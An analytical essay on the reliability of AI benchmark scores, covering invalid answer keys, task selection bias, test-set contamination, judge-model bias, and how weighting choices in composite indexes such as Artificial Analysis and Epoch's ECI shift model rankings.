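Top scores on GPQA Diamond are now high enough for invalid questions to matter. LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 198 questions are invalid, or between 10 and 20 questions, which would cap scores at about 95%. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the best score is 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra at the xhigh effort setting, so Astra misses about seven questions. If 10 questions are invalid, it must have matched the answer key on at least three of them, which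 could be luck, since each question has four options. If 20 are invalid, it must have matched the key on at least 13.

The estimate may be too high, or some "invalid" questions may be vaguely worded but still have a key that is the most sensible choice. Astra may also have seen the published answers. The score is consistent with all three explanations, so a 96% on this benchmark is no longer better evidence of scientific ability than a 94%. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* ranking, where the top two models are only half a question apart.

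The worst known case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs it, once assumed that 10% of the problems had errors. It considered that estimate conservative and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that this version addresses errors in 42% of problems.

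In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. OpenAI's 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra is from the corrected version. Models that can solve such problems are also good at finding mistakes in them, so they will probably find errors in more benchmarks.

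### Choosing tasks that a model fails

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 calibrated its tasks against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with good reason. A task that every model passes adds nothing to the difference between any two models' scores, but testers still have to pay to run it. The Terminal-Bench team reports that every model tested on both benchmarks scored more than ten points lower on the science tasks than on the general Terminal-Bench 3.0, and says that it intended this drop.

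This kind of selection puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. Suppose scientists write 200 tasks, and models A and B each solve 100 of them, though not the same 100.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 60 | 40 |
| A fails | 40 | 60 |

The scientists test only A and keep the 100 tasks it fails. A now scores 0% and B scores 40%, although the two were equally good on the original set. The gap shrinks but remains if the scientists also keep a random half of the tasks that A solves. The benchmark then has 150 tasks, of which A solves 50 (33%) and B about 70 (47%).

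Selecting questions that a model fails lowers its score, but chance reduces this effect because the model may fail a question once and answer it correctly later. Humanity's Last Exam reports that its screening models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% when retested, although they had failed nearly every question during screening. OpenAI's o1, one of the screening models, scored 8.0%. DeepSeek R1, which was not used for screening, scored 8.5% on the text questions. Despite the similar scores, o1 may well have been the better model on questions chosen without regard to whether it could answer them.

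Task selection on Terminal-Bench-Science most clearly exaggerates progress between model generations. The gains of GPT-6 Astra over Sol and of Claude Opus 5.5 over Opus 5 are larger than they would be on unselected tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 may have the same cause.

Task selection affects the comparison between Astra and Opus 5.5 less. The screening used neither model, but it used a close relative of each. If new models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the handicap should be similar for both. Selection also can't explain why open-weight models do poorly. The tasks were chosen to be hard for Opus 5 and Sol, yet those two still ranked first and second when the benchmark came out, ahead of the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3.

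The Terminal-Bench team plans to calibrate each release against the best models available at the time. If it uses Astra to calibrate version 0.2, Astra will be at a disadvantage on that version to any model the team leaves out. A change of leader between versions would then be weak evidence that the new leader is better.

Artificial Analysis used a different rule to make the hard subset of CritPt v2. It dropped the 30 of 70 physics problems that seven frontier models had all solved in all five attempts. The rule treats the seven models alike, because a single failure by any of them keeps a problem in, but it makes the gaps between scores look bigger. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the hard subset and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also solve the 30 dropped problems every time, their scores on all 70 would be 84% and 78%. Astra's lead would still be the same four to five problems, so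 the evidence that it is better would be unchanged, even though the lead is 11 points on the subset and would be 6 on the full set.

The subset can also make a model that wasn't among the seven look better than it should. Suppose such a model solves 24 of the 30 easy problems and 24 of the 40 hard ones, while one of the seven solves all 30 easy problems and 24 hard ones. The first model is almost nine percentage points behind on the full set but tied on the hard subset, because its failures on easy problems no longer count. Artificial Analysis also reports scores on all 70 problems, which are better for comparing any model that might be unreliable on easy problems.

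Selecting for difficulty also raises the share of problems with wrong answer keys. If three of the 70 problems had wrong keys, no model would have solved them consistently, so all three would be among the remaining 40. The error rate would rise from 4% to 7.5%.

### Public questions and private test sets

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes benchmark questions. Anyone can download the Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond questions for free, and contributors to Terminal-Bench-Science propose and discuss their tasks openly on GitHub. Developers can try to filter these pages out of the training data, but copies and discussions of the questions are harder to catch. Audits add to the problem. For example, Zhai and colleagues published corrected answers and solutions.

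A model that would solve 60% of a test without memorisation scores 64% if it has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions. An equally able model that has memorised none of them scores 60%, so the four-point gap looks like a difference in ability. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on an old benchmark's questions, so memorisation tends to raise their scores more.

An agent with web access can also find answers during the test. Before its final release, Humanity's Last Exam looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those that were easy to look up. This hardly changed scores. The check covered ordinary web pages, but the exam's answer key is now online too. Claude Fable 5.1 scores about four points higher with tools than without, and the two scores don't show how much of the gain comes from calculation, legitimate research or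 finding the key.

The evidence that leading models have memorised scientific benchmarks is mostly indirect. GPQA Diamond scores above the estimated cap are a weak hint of it. Phan and colleagues list models released after Humanity's Last Exam separately, because their developers had access to the questions. GPT-5, one of these later models, scored 25.3%, while the best earlier model scored 8.5%. Real progress could explain the jump, but so could exposure to the questions or the removal of questions that the earlier models could answer.

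Testers can check whether a model has memorised a benchmark's public questions by also giving it similar private ones, on which a model that has memorised the public set will do worse. The exam has a held-out set for this purpose. Other testers replace questions once they are public. When Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions from the earlier version that it had published. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, it gives zero to any attempt that a scanner flags for looking up the solution.

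Outsiders cannot check questions that are kept private. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so outside mathematicians had little chance to notice the errors in more than a third of the set. Humanity's Last Exam also had errors in its answer key, but FutureHouse and Alibaba could check it because the questions were public.

Some developers may also have more access to a private benchmark than others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in OpenAI's own table. Even without such a deal, testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

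A good compromise would be to publish old questions for inspection and keep new ones of the same kind private. Humanity's Last Exam describes a planned version called HLE-Rolling that will be updated regularly with new questions. For private sets, a tester could also invite outside experts to audit a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. A sample of 200 problems would have been more than enough to show that FrontierMath's error rate was far above 10%.

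### Test scripts, rubrics and judge models

Test scripts are the most consistent graders because they apply the same checks to every model, and writing style doesn't affect the score. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a task counts as solved only if the agent passes every test in the task's script.

A grading script can reject a valid answer that its author didn't foresee, such as a correct distance in metres when the script expects kilometres. It can also accept a file with the right format but the wrong analysis. The same script grades every model, but a model that happens to answer in the way the author expected has an advantage. The Terminal-Bench team says it will retire tasks that turn out to be underspecified.

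Many scientific answers are too varied for a script to grade, so testers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets, and have a judge model decide whether the answer meets each one. Small errors by the judge can add up. GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, and its main score counts an answer only if it meets all of its criteria. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria, a flawless answer to a typical task with 13 criteria will fail about 12% of the time, while a score that averaged the criteria would fall by only one percentage point.

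On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge model has the easier task of checking whether final answers match the key, whatever their format. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for another answer. This leaves little room for bias, but it also means the judge will grade against the key even when the key is wrong.

Judges can still make many mistakes in this kind of comparison. Researchers graded five models' answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems with two judges, the specialised Omni-Judge and the general-purpose GPT-5 mini. The choice of judge changed the ranking of the models. Human auditors examined cases where the judges disagreed on a sound question and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. An audit of disagreements misses the mistakes that both judges make, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 mini is nearly always right.

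Newer judges seem to have reduced the problem. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three of its tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human graders. Most models' scores on the overall index changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. Muse Spark 1.2 changed the most, gaining 2.7 points. The index averages many tests, though, so scores on the three regraded tests may have changed by more. The update also changed a banking test, which may have affected the index too.

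A judge may also prefer answers from its own model family. Accurate models tend to give the same wrong answers, so a judge without a reliable answer key may accept a mistake that it would have made itself. Models from one developer probably share more mistakes than models from different developers. They may also share a writing style, and hiding the model's name, as Artificial Analysis does on GDP.pdf, doesn't hide that style.

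The HLE-Diamond judge is an OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by four points, so bias toward OpenAI can't explain the order at the top. Such bias is harder to rule out on HealthBench Professional, because OpenAI's lead is small and the judge, GPT-5.4, grades free-text answers against a rubric. Artificial Analysis uses the same judge when it runs that test, so its scores can't show whether the judge favours OpenAI. Regrading the existing answers with a Claude or Gemini judge would be a cheap way to check.

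Artificial Analysis says it uses panels of three judges on some tests because a single judge can be biased towards answers from its own model or family. It doesn't say how large that bias was with a single judge. On MLCR-AA, a science test with 60 questions, an answer passes if at least two of the three judges accept it, so one biased judge can't pass a bad answer alone. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the panel has a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model, but only one of them decides each check.

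That arrangement spreads the bias among the three families without removing it. If each judge passed its own family's work six percentage points too often, Claude, GPT and Gemini models would each gain two points. Comparisons among those three families would be fair, but Kimi, DeepSeek and Grok models would be at a disadvantage because the panel has no judge from their families. A majority vote would reduce that disadvantage but triple the grading cost.

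## Averages over unlike tasks

Even with correct answer keys and fair graders, someone has to combine many results into one score. Terminal-Bench-Science's headline score averages over tasks as different as ranking genomic prediction models and finding a crack in a mechanical part. Composite indexes go further and average science tests with coding and office work. Changing the weight given to each part can reverse the order of two models even if all their answers stay the same.

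These averages all have the same form. If s₁, s₂ and so on are a model's scores in each field, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, then

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

When tasks are scored pass or fail, the average score is the chance that the model succeeds at a randomly drawn task, where the chance of drawing from each field equals that field's weight in the average. The score describes the model's usefulness to someone whose work has the same mix of fields, and few people have such work.

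### Five sciences in one score

On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 every task counts equally, so each field's weight is its share of the 70 tasks. Those shares depend on which tasks scientists proposed and reviewers accepted, not on how many people work in a field or how much its results matter. The table shows four models' averages with tasks weighted equally and with fields weighted equally, calculated from Snorkel AI's scores by field.

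| Field | Tasks | Weight if tasks count equally | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 27% | 59.6% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 24% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 24% | 80.4% | 76.5% | 11.8% | 3.9% |
| Engineering | 9 | 13% | 70.4% | 63.0% | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 11% | 79.2% | 62.5% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
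| Task-weighted average | 70 | | 68.1% | 63.3% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Domain-weighted average | 70 | | 69.7% | 63.4% | 15.3% | 16.6% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher than Grok 4.7 when all tasks are weighted equally, but lower when the five fields are weighted equally. DeepSeek does better in the physical and mathematical sciences, which have 34 tasks between them, while Grok does better in engineering and the Earth sciences, which have 17. Weighting the fields equally raises each Earth science task's share of the score from 1.4% to 2.5% and lowers each life science task's share from 1.4% to 1.1%.

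Neither weighting gives a reliable ranking of the two models. DeepSeek's task-weighted lead is three passes out of 210, and Grok's domain-weighted lead would disappear if Grok had failed two more of its 24 Earth science trials. Both leads are between 1 and 1.5 points, and the margin of error on each is about 7 points even if all the trials are independent.

Counting fields equally also makes the average less precise, because it depends more on the fields with the fewest tasks. If field j has n_j tasks, the average is about as precise as a simple average over

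1 / (w₁²/n₁ + w₂²/n₂ + …)

tasks. For five equal weights, that comes to 61 or 62 tasks instead of 70, which widens the interval by about 7%. That is a modest price for anyone who has a good reason to care about the five fields equally.

The choice of weights makes less difference among the leaders. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 grows from 4.8 points to 6.3 when fields count equally, because this gives more weight to the Earth sciences, where its lead is largest. Opus 5.5 is ahead only in the physical sciences, by one trial. It would rank first overall only if the physical sciences had more than two thirds of the weight, even with all the rest on the mathematical sciences, where Astra's lead is smallest.

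The same check gives similar results for all 17 models on the leaderboard. Of their 136 pairs, only DeepSeek and Grok change order when the five fields are given equal weight. In 82 pairs, one model does at least as well as the other in every field, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. Astra and Opus 5.5 beat each of the other 15 models in every field. The other 54 pairs could change order under some weights, and most of them involve models that score below 25%.

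### Rankings within one field

Chemists and geologists would learn more from a reliable score for their own field than from the average, but the benchmark has too few tasks in each field to provide one. Each field score comes from 8 to 19 tasks and 24 to 57 trials.

The five field rankings contain 80 pairs of adjacent models. When every trial is treated as independent, which makes the margins too small, the unpaired formula still resolves only two of those pairs: Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in the physical sciences and Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 in the mathematical sciences. If trials of the same task always agree, only the lead in the mathematical sciences remains resolved. Models further apart in a ranking are easier to separate.

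Even a large lead within a field may be due to chance. In the Earth sciences, Astra leads Opus 5.5 by almost 17 points, with 19 passes against 15. The margin of error is at least 25 points, so this lead gives a climate laboratory little reason to choose Astra. If Astra passed all three trials of a task that Opus 5.5 failed three times, that task alone would account for three of Astra's four extra passes.

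One model's scores in different fields are also hard to compare, because the tasks in one field may be easier. Astra's 80% in mathematics and 59% in physical science don't show that it is better at mathematics. A comparison with an older model helps a little. Claude Opus 5 passed 25% of the mathematical trials and 27% of the physical ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for it. Opus 5.5 gained 51 points on Opus 5 in the mathematical sciences, 33 in the physical sciences and 17 in the Earth sciences. The overall gain of 33 points therefore matches the gain in the physical sciences but may greatly understate the progress in mathematics. However, the Earth science figures are noisy. Even under the most generous assumptions, the contrast between 51 and 17 is barely larger than its margin of error, and it stands out only because it is the largest in the table.

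### What the Artificial Analysis index contains

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter. This describes version 5.0.1, which has been current since November 2026. The last column of the table shows each evaluation's weight divided by its number of tasks.

| Category | Evaluation | Tasks | Weight | Index points per task |
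|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 15% | 0.16 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hardest problems | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
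| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 15% | 0.005 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

One physics problem from CritPt counts as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond or 33 tasks from AutomationBench. The science quarter of the index has only 110 tasks, 40 of them in physics. HLE-Diamond also contains science questions but counts under "general". If it were counted as science, science would make up as much as 35% of the index.

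Because science has so few tasks, it adds a lot of uncertainty to the total. For independent tests,

SE of the index = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + …)

The standard error is largest for a model that passes half the tasks and gets the same result on every trial of a task. It is then √(0.25/70), or 6.0 points, on Terminal-Bench-Science and √(0.25/40), or 7.9 points, on CritPt. Multiplied by the weights, these become 0.90 and 0.79 index points, which combine to a standard error of 1.2. So even if the other seven evaluations were perfectly precise, the 95% interval would extend about 2.3 points either side of the index score. If all trials were independent, it would extend about 1.2 points either side.

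Applying the same worst-case calculation to every evaluation except AA-Briefcase, which doesn't use a simple pass rate, gives a combined standard error of about 1.5 points. Science contributes about 60% of the corresponding variance, though it makes up 25% of the index's weight.

During version 4, the company gave a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for its index, after repeating each test more than ten times on certain models. This interval covers only reruns of the index on the same tasks. It is plausible for that purpose, since run-to-run variance in the current index, again without AA-Briefcase, gives an interval of about ±0.9 points if trials agree as often as in the coding experiment of Zhou and colleagues. An interval that also allows for a different choice of tasks is about three times as wide.

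When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Both scores are rounded, so the actual gap could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly two points. The index provides almost no evidence that either model would lead on another set of similar tasks. Claude Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in November is close to the margin of error, which is just under four points for an unpaired comparison and just under three if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5.

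### How the weights chose a leader

Astra led Opus 5.5 on both science tests in October but came second overall. Opus 5.5 was ahead on FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience.

Combining the two science tests in the index's proportions gives Astra about 67 and Opus 5.5 about 60. That lead of nearly seven points adds 1.7 points to Astra's total. Opus still finished a point ahead, so it must have gained about 2.7 points on Astra in the other three quarters of the index. The two models would tie if science counted for about 35% of the total instead of 25%, though rounding makes the exact figure uncertain. Astra's CritPt score comes from high effort and its total of 57 from max, so its science lead at max may be a little smaller.

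No one can show that science should count for 25% of the index rather than 35%. Artificial Analysis says its index may not apply directly to every use, but maintains that it is more useful than any other single metric. If a laboratory that only does science gave the science category all the weight, Astra would lead. But the margin of error on that lead is about seven points at best and 13 at worst, so dropping the irrelevant tests also loses most of the index's precision.

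Six models lead at least one of the nine evaluations. Opus 5.5 leads three and Astra two, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder Full lead one each, so each of the six would come first under some set of weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the extreme case because it has the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but a total 12 points below the leader's.

A model's total can also be a poor guide to its science score. In Raschka's (2026) gallery of language-model designs, Mistral Large 4 has an index total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model with 26 in all four categories would have the same total and twice the science score.

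### One month, two models, three results

The weights and tests in the index also change over time. All nine evaluations in the current version were added or changed in September or October 2026. The effect of these changes is easiest to see in September, when the company published several versions of the index within weeks and the leading models stayed the same.

| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
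|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, on 3 September | 66 | 61 | 61 |
| 4.2, on 4 September | First | Second | 4 points below Astra |
| 4.3, later in September | 53 | 53 | 47 |

Fable 5.1 went from a five-point lead over Astra to a tie, as Artificial Analysis confirms in its announcement of version 4.3. Astra went from a tie with its predecessor, Sol, to a six-point lead. Astra's score fell by eight points because the tests got harder, then rose to 57 in version 5. Comparing Astra's 61 from early September with Opus 5.5's 58 from October would put the two models in the wrong order.

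Changes to the index's tests produced this shift. Version 4.2 introduced AA-Briefcase, with a weight of 15%, and GDP.pdf, with 10%. The older agent tests fell from 34% of the index to 15%. One of them was GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Astra had scored about 80 Elo points below Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. (Elo is a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons.) On AA-Briefcase, which also tests office work, Astra was about 80 points above Sol. On GDP.pdf, Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. At the new weight, that difference adds 0.7 points to Astra's index score relative to Fable 5.1's.

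Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Astra scored 59.1% on it, Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% and Sol scored 39.9%. The test makes up 10% of the overall score, so it adds 0.7 points more to Astra's score than to Fable's, and 1.9 more than to Sol's.

Science had little to do with the tie. In versions 4.2 and 4.3, the science category consisted of Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt and had a weight of 20%, down from 24% in version 4.1. Version 5 raised the weight to 25%, moved the exam's successor to the general category, added Terminal-Bench-Science, and dropped SciCode, one of the two tests on which the company had said Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 28 points on the official Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard. If the gap is similar in the company's harness, adding that test at a 15% weight moves the two models about four index points apart.

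Astra had looked no better than Sol the day before, so the timing may raise suspicion that Artificial Analysis adjusted the index for that reason. The company said it had been building version 5 for months, had deliberately kept the index stable during the major launches, and had brought some changes forward because models were improving so quickly. The changes are also defensible on technical grounds, since version 4.2 dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and doubled the share of private test material to 40%. But outsiders can't tell whether Astra's result influenced the timing, and choosing the tests involves judgments that can move the leading models' scores by several points.

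The gap between closed and open-weight models changed even more. According to Artificial Analysis, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. In version 5 that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. Almost four of the 12 points come from its deficit to Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, and another three come from its deficit on HLE-Diamond. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who doesn't know that the version changed would conclude that open-weight models had suddenly lost ground.

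Publishing scores from the old and new versions side by side would prevent much of this confusion. In his gallery, Raschka keeps the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and records the date of each. He warns that scores from different versions may differ because of changes in the tests as well as in the models.

### Epoch's alternative to fixed weights

A weighted average requires a score for every model on every benchmark. Most models lack some scores, because developers and testers choose different benchmarks and old models were never run on new ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, and is meant to work despite these gaps.

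It assumes that each model has one general ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is then a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. Epoch AI fits all the abilities and difficulties jointly to find the values that best reproduce the existing scores.

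An invented example shows how the fit handles missing scores. Model A took only an easy test and scored 90%. Model B took only a hard test and scored 40%. Model C took both, scoring 85% on the easy test and 45% on the hard one. A did slightly better than C on the easy test, and C did slightly better than B on the hard one, so the fit ranks them A, C, B. A simple average of the available scores would put C, at 65%, well below A, at 90%, mainly because C also took the hard test.

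The curve also reduces the influence of saturated benchmarks automatically. Suppose two models have abilities of 164 and 166. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, they should score 60% and 65%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, they should score 96.8% and 97.3%. The easier benchmark hardly separates them, so it has little effect on their estimated order.

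Unlike the Artificial Analysis index, the ECI has no published list of percentage weights, but the choice of benchmarks still affects how much each subject counts. If a third of them were in mathematics, strength in mathematics would raise a model's ECI a lot. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out tests with Elo ratings because the method needs scores between 0 and 1. It also warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain. This is a serious limitation for science, where a laboratory may want a specialised model.

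In September, Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall ECI, 166 to 164, but not in every subject. Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on a version of the ECI for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1, 164 to 167, on a version for software engineering. The two models' order in September also depended on the index. Fable was first in versions 4.1.1 and 4.2 of one company's index and tied in version 4.3. None of these figures measures natural science on its own.

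### How precise an ECI value is

Epoch AI's confidence intervals for the ECI are wide. In its data on how long each leading model stayed ahead, GPT-5.5 Pro has an ECI of 161.3 (interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). GPT-5, released eight months before GPT-5.5 Pro, has 150.0. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is therefore about as wide as OpenAI's gain over those eight months.

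The intervals extend about nine points upward but only three downward. One likely reason is that the best models score near the top of many benchmarks, where the logistic curve is flat. A score of 97% rules out low ability but is consistent with a wide range of high abilities.

Another Epoch AI table, on the trend among leading models, reverses the order, with Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9, half as wide as in the other table). Different data or methods could explain these discrepancies. Because Epoch AI fits all the data at once, a new result for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the ECI of every model that took the benchmark, even those that nobody has tested again.

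Even when two models' ECI intervals overlap, their order can be more certain than the intervals suggest, because some of the uncertainty affects all the top models in the same direction. For example, if a hard benchmark turns out to be harder than Epoch AI had estimated, every model that did well on it moves up. Epoch AI could show how certain the order is by publishing an interval for the difference, or the share of its simulated fits in which one model scores higher. Without either, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is only a weak reason to prefer Astra.

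### The case for one number

A composite index still has two advantages over a single test. Averaging many tests cancels much of the noise in each. Nine equally weighted tests, each with an independent standard error of 5 points, give an average with a standard error of 1.7. A fault in one test also has less effect on the total. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judge models for three evaluations, most models' totals moved by less than a point.

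Models' abilities in different fields are also correlated. Across the 17 models on the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, scores in the life sciences and the mathematical sciences have a correlation of 0.94, although the tasks have little in common. A new model that does very well in one field will probably also do well in the other. Such correlations are the main reason the ECI can use a single ability to describe scores on so many benchmarks.

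However, most of that correlation comes from the large differences between the best models and the rest. Among the 11 models that score below 16% overall, the correlation between the same two fields is −0.3, which is compatible with no relationship. Noise is part of the reason, since these models pass only a handful of trials in each field. Still, the contrast shows that an overall score, which can separate a strong model from a weak one across many subjects, is much less useful for judging which of two similar models is better at a particular science.

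### The case against it

One objection to these averages concerns the weights, and index builders disagree about how to choose them. Kan and colleagues criticise other broad tests for selecting domains by their share of the economy. Their own test, GDPx, covers the domains where they expect frontier models to have the most impact, so it includes chip design and quantitative trading and leaves out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for tracking what frontier models are worth to the customers who pay most for them, but it would be a poor way to choose a model for a university's geology department. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, although they call it bad at software engineering.

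A composite also has to put unlike scores on one scale, and the conversion acts as another set of weights. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which have no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 66%. Another 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index, the same as passing three or four more of the 70 science tasks. If the company divided by 1,500 instead, those 100 Elo points would add a third more to the index, although the official weight would still be 15%.

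A test's influence on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much the models' scores differ. GPQA Diamond counted for 6% of the index in the summer, but Astra's 1.4-point lead over Sol on that test contributed less than 0.1 index points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, and Astra's 19-point lead over Sol there contributed almost two. Terminal-Bench therefore did more than 20 times as much as GPQA Diamond to separate these two models, although its weight is less than twice as large.

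Equal totals can also hide differences that matter to a scientist. When Astra and Sol tied at 61, Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. A chemist who asks for reference values would care about that difference. Effort settings can also involve a trade-off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on the index at max effort and 55 at high effort, but it got its best result on the CritPt physics problems at high effort. A physicist who chose max effort for its higher index score would pay more and might get worse answers to physics problems.

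### How stable the rankings are

Replacing tests affects comparisons between models much more than reweighting tasks or changing how ratings are fitted. Reweighting the same tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science reversed the order of one pair of models out of 136. Artificial Analysis reports that the order of the models stayed largely the same when it changed how it fits Elo ratings. Replacing tests, however, erased a five-point lead in September and quadrupled the open-weight gap in October.

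This difference is expected, because reweighting changes a model's total only to the extent that its scores differ between the parts, and a model that is good at most of them stays near the top. A new test adds information, but also noise from a new sample of tasks, and it may measure an ability that none of the old tests covered. The fairest check of a composite ranking is therefore to recalculate it with each test left out in turn. If the leader changes when one test is removed, the lead depends on the decision to include that test.

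Ranking first also doesn't mean a model is good enough for the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI values at the time, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.
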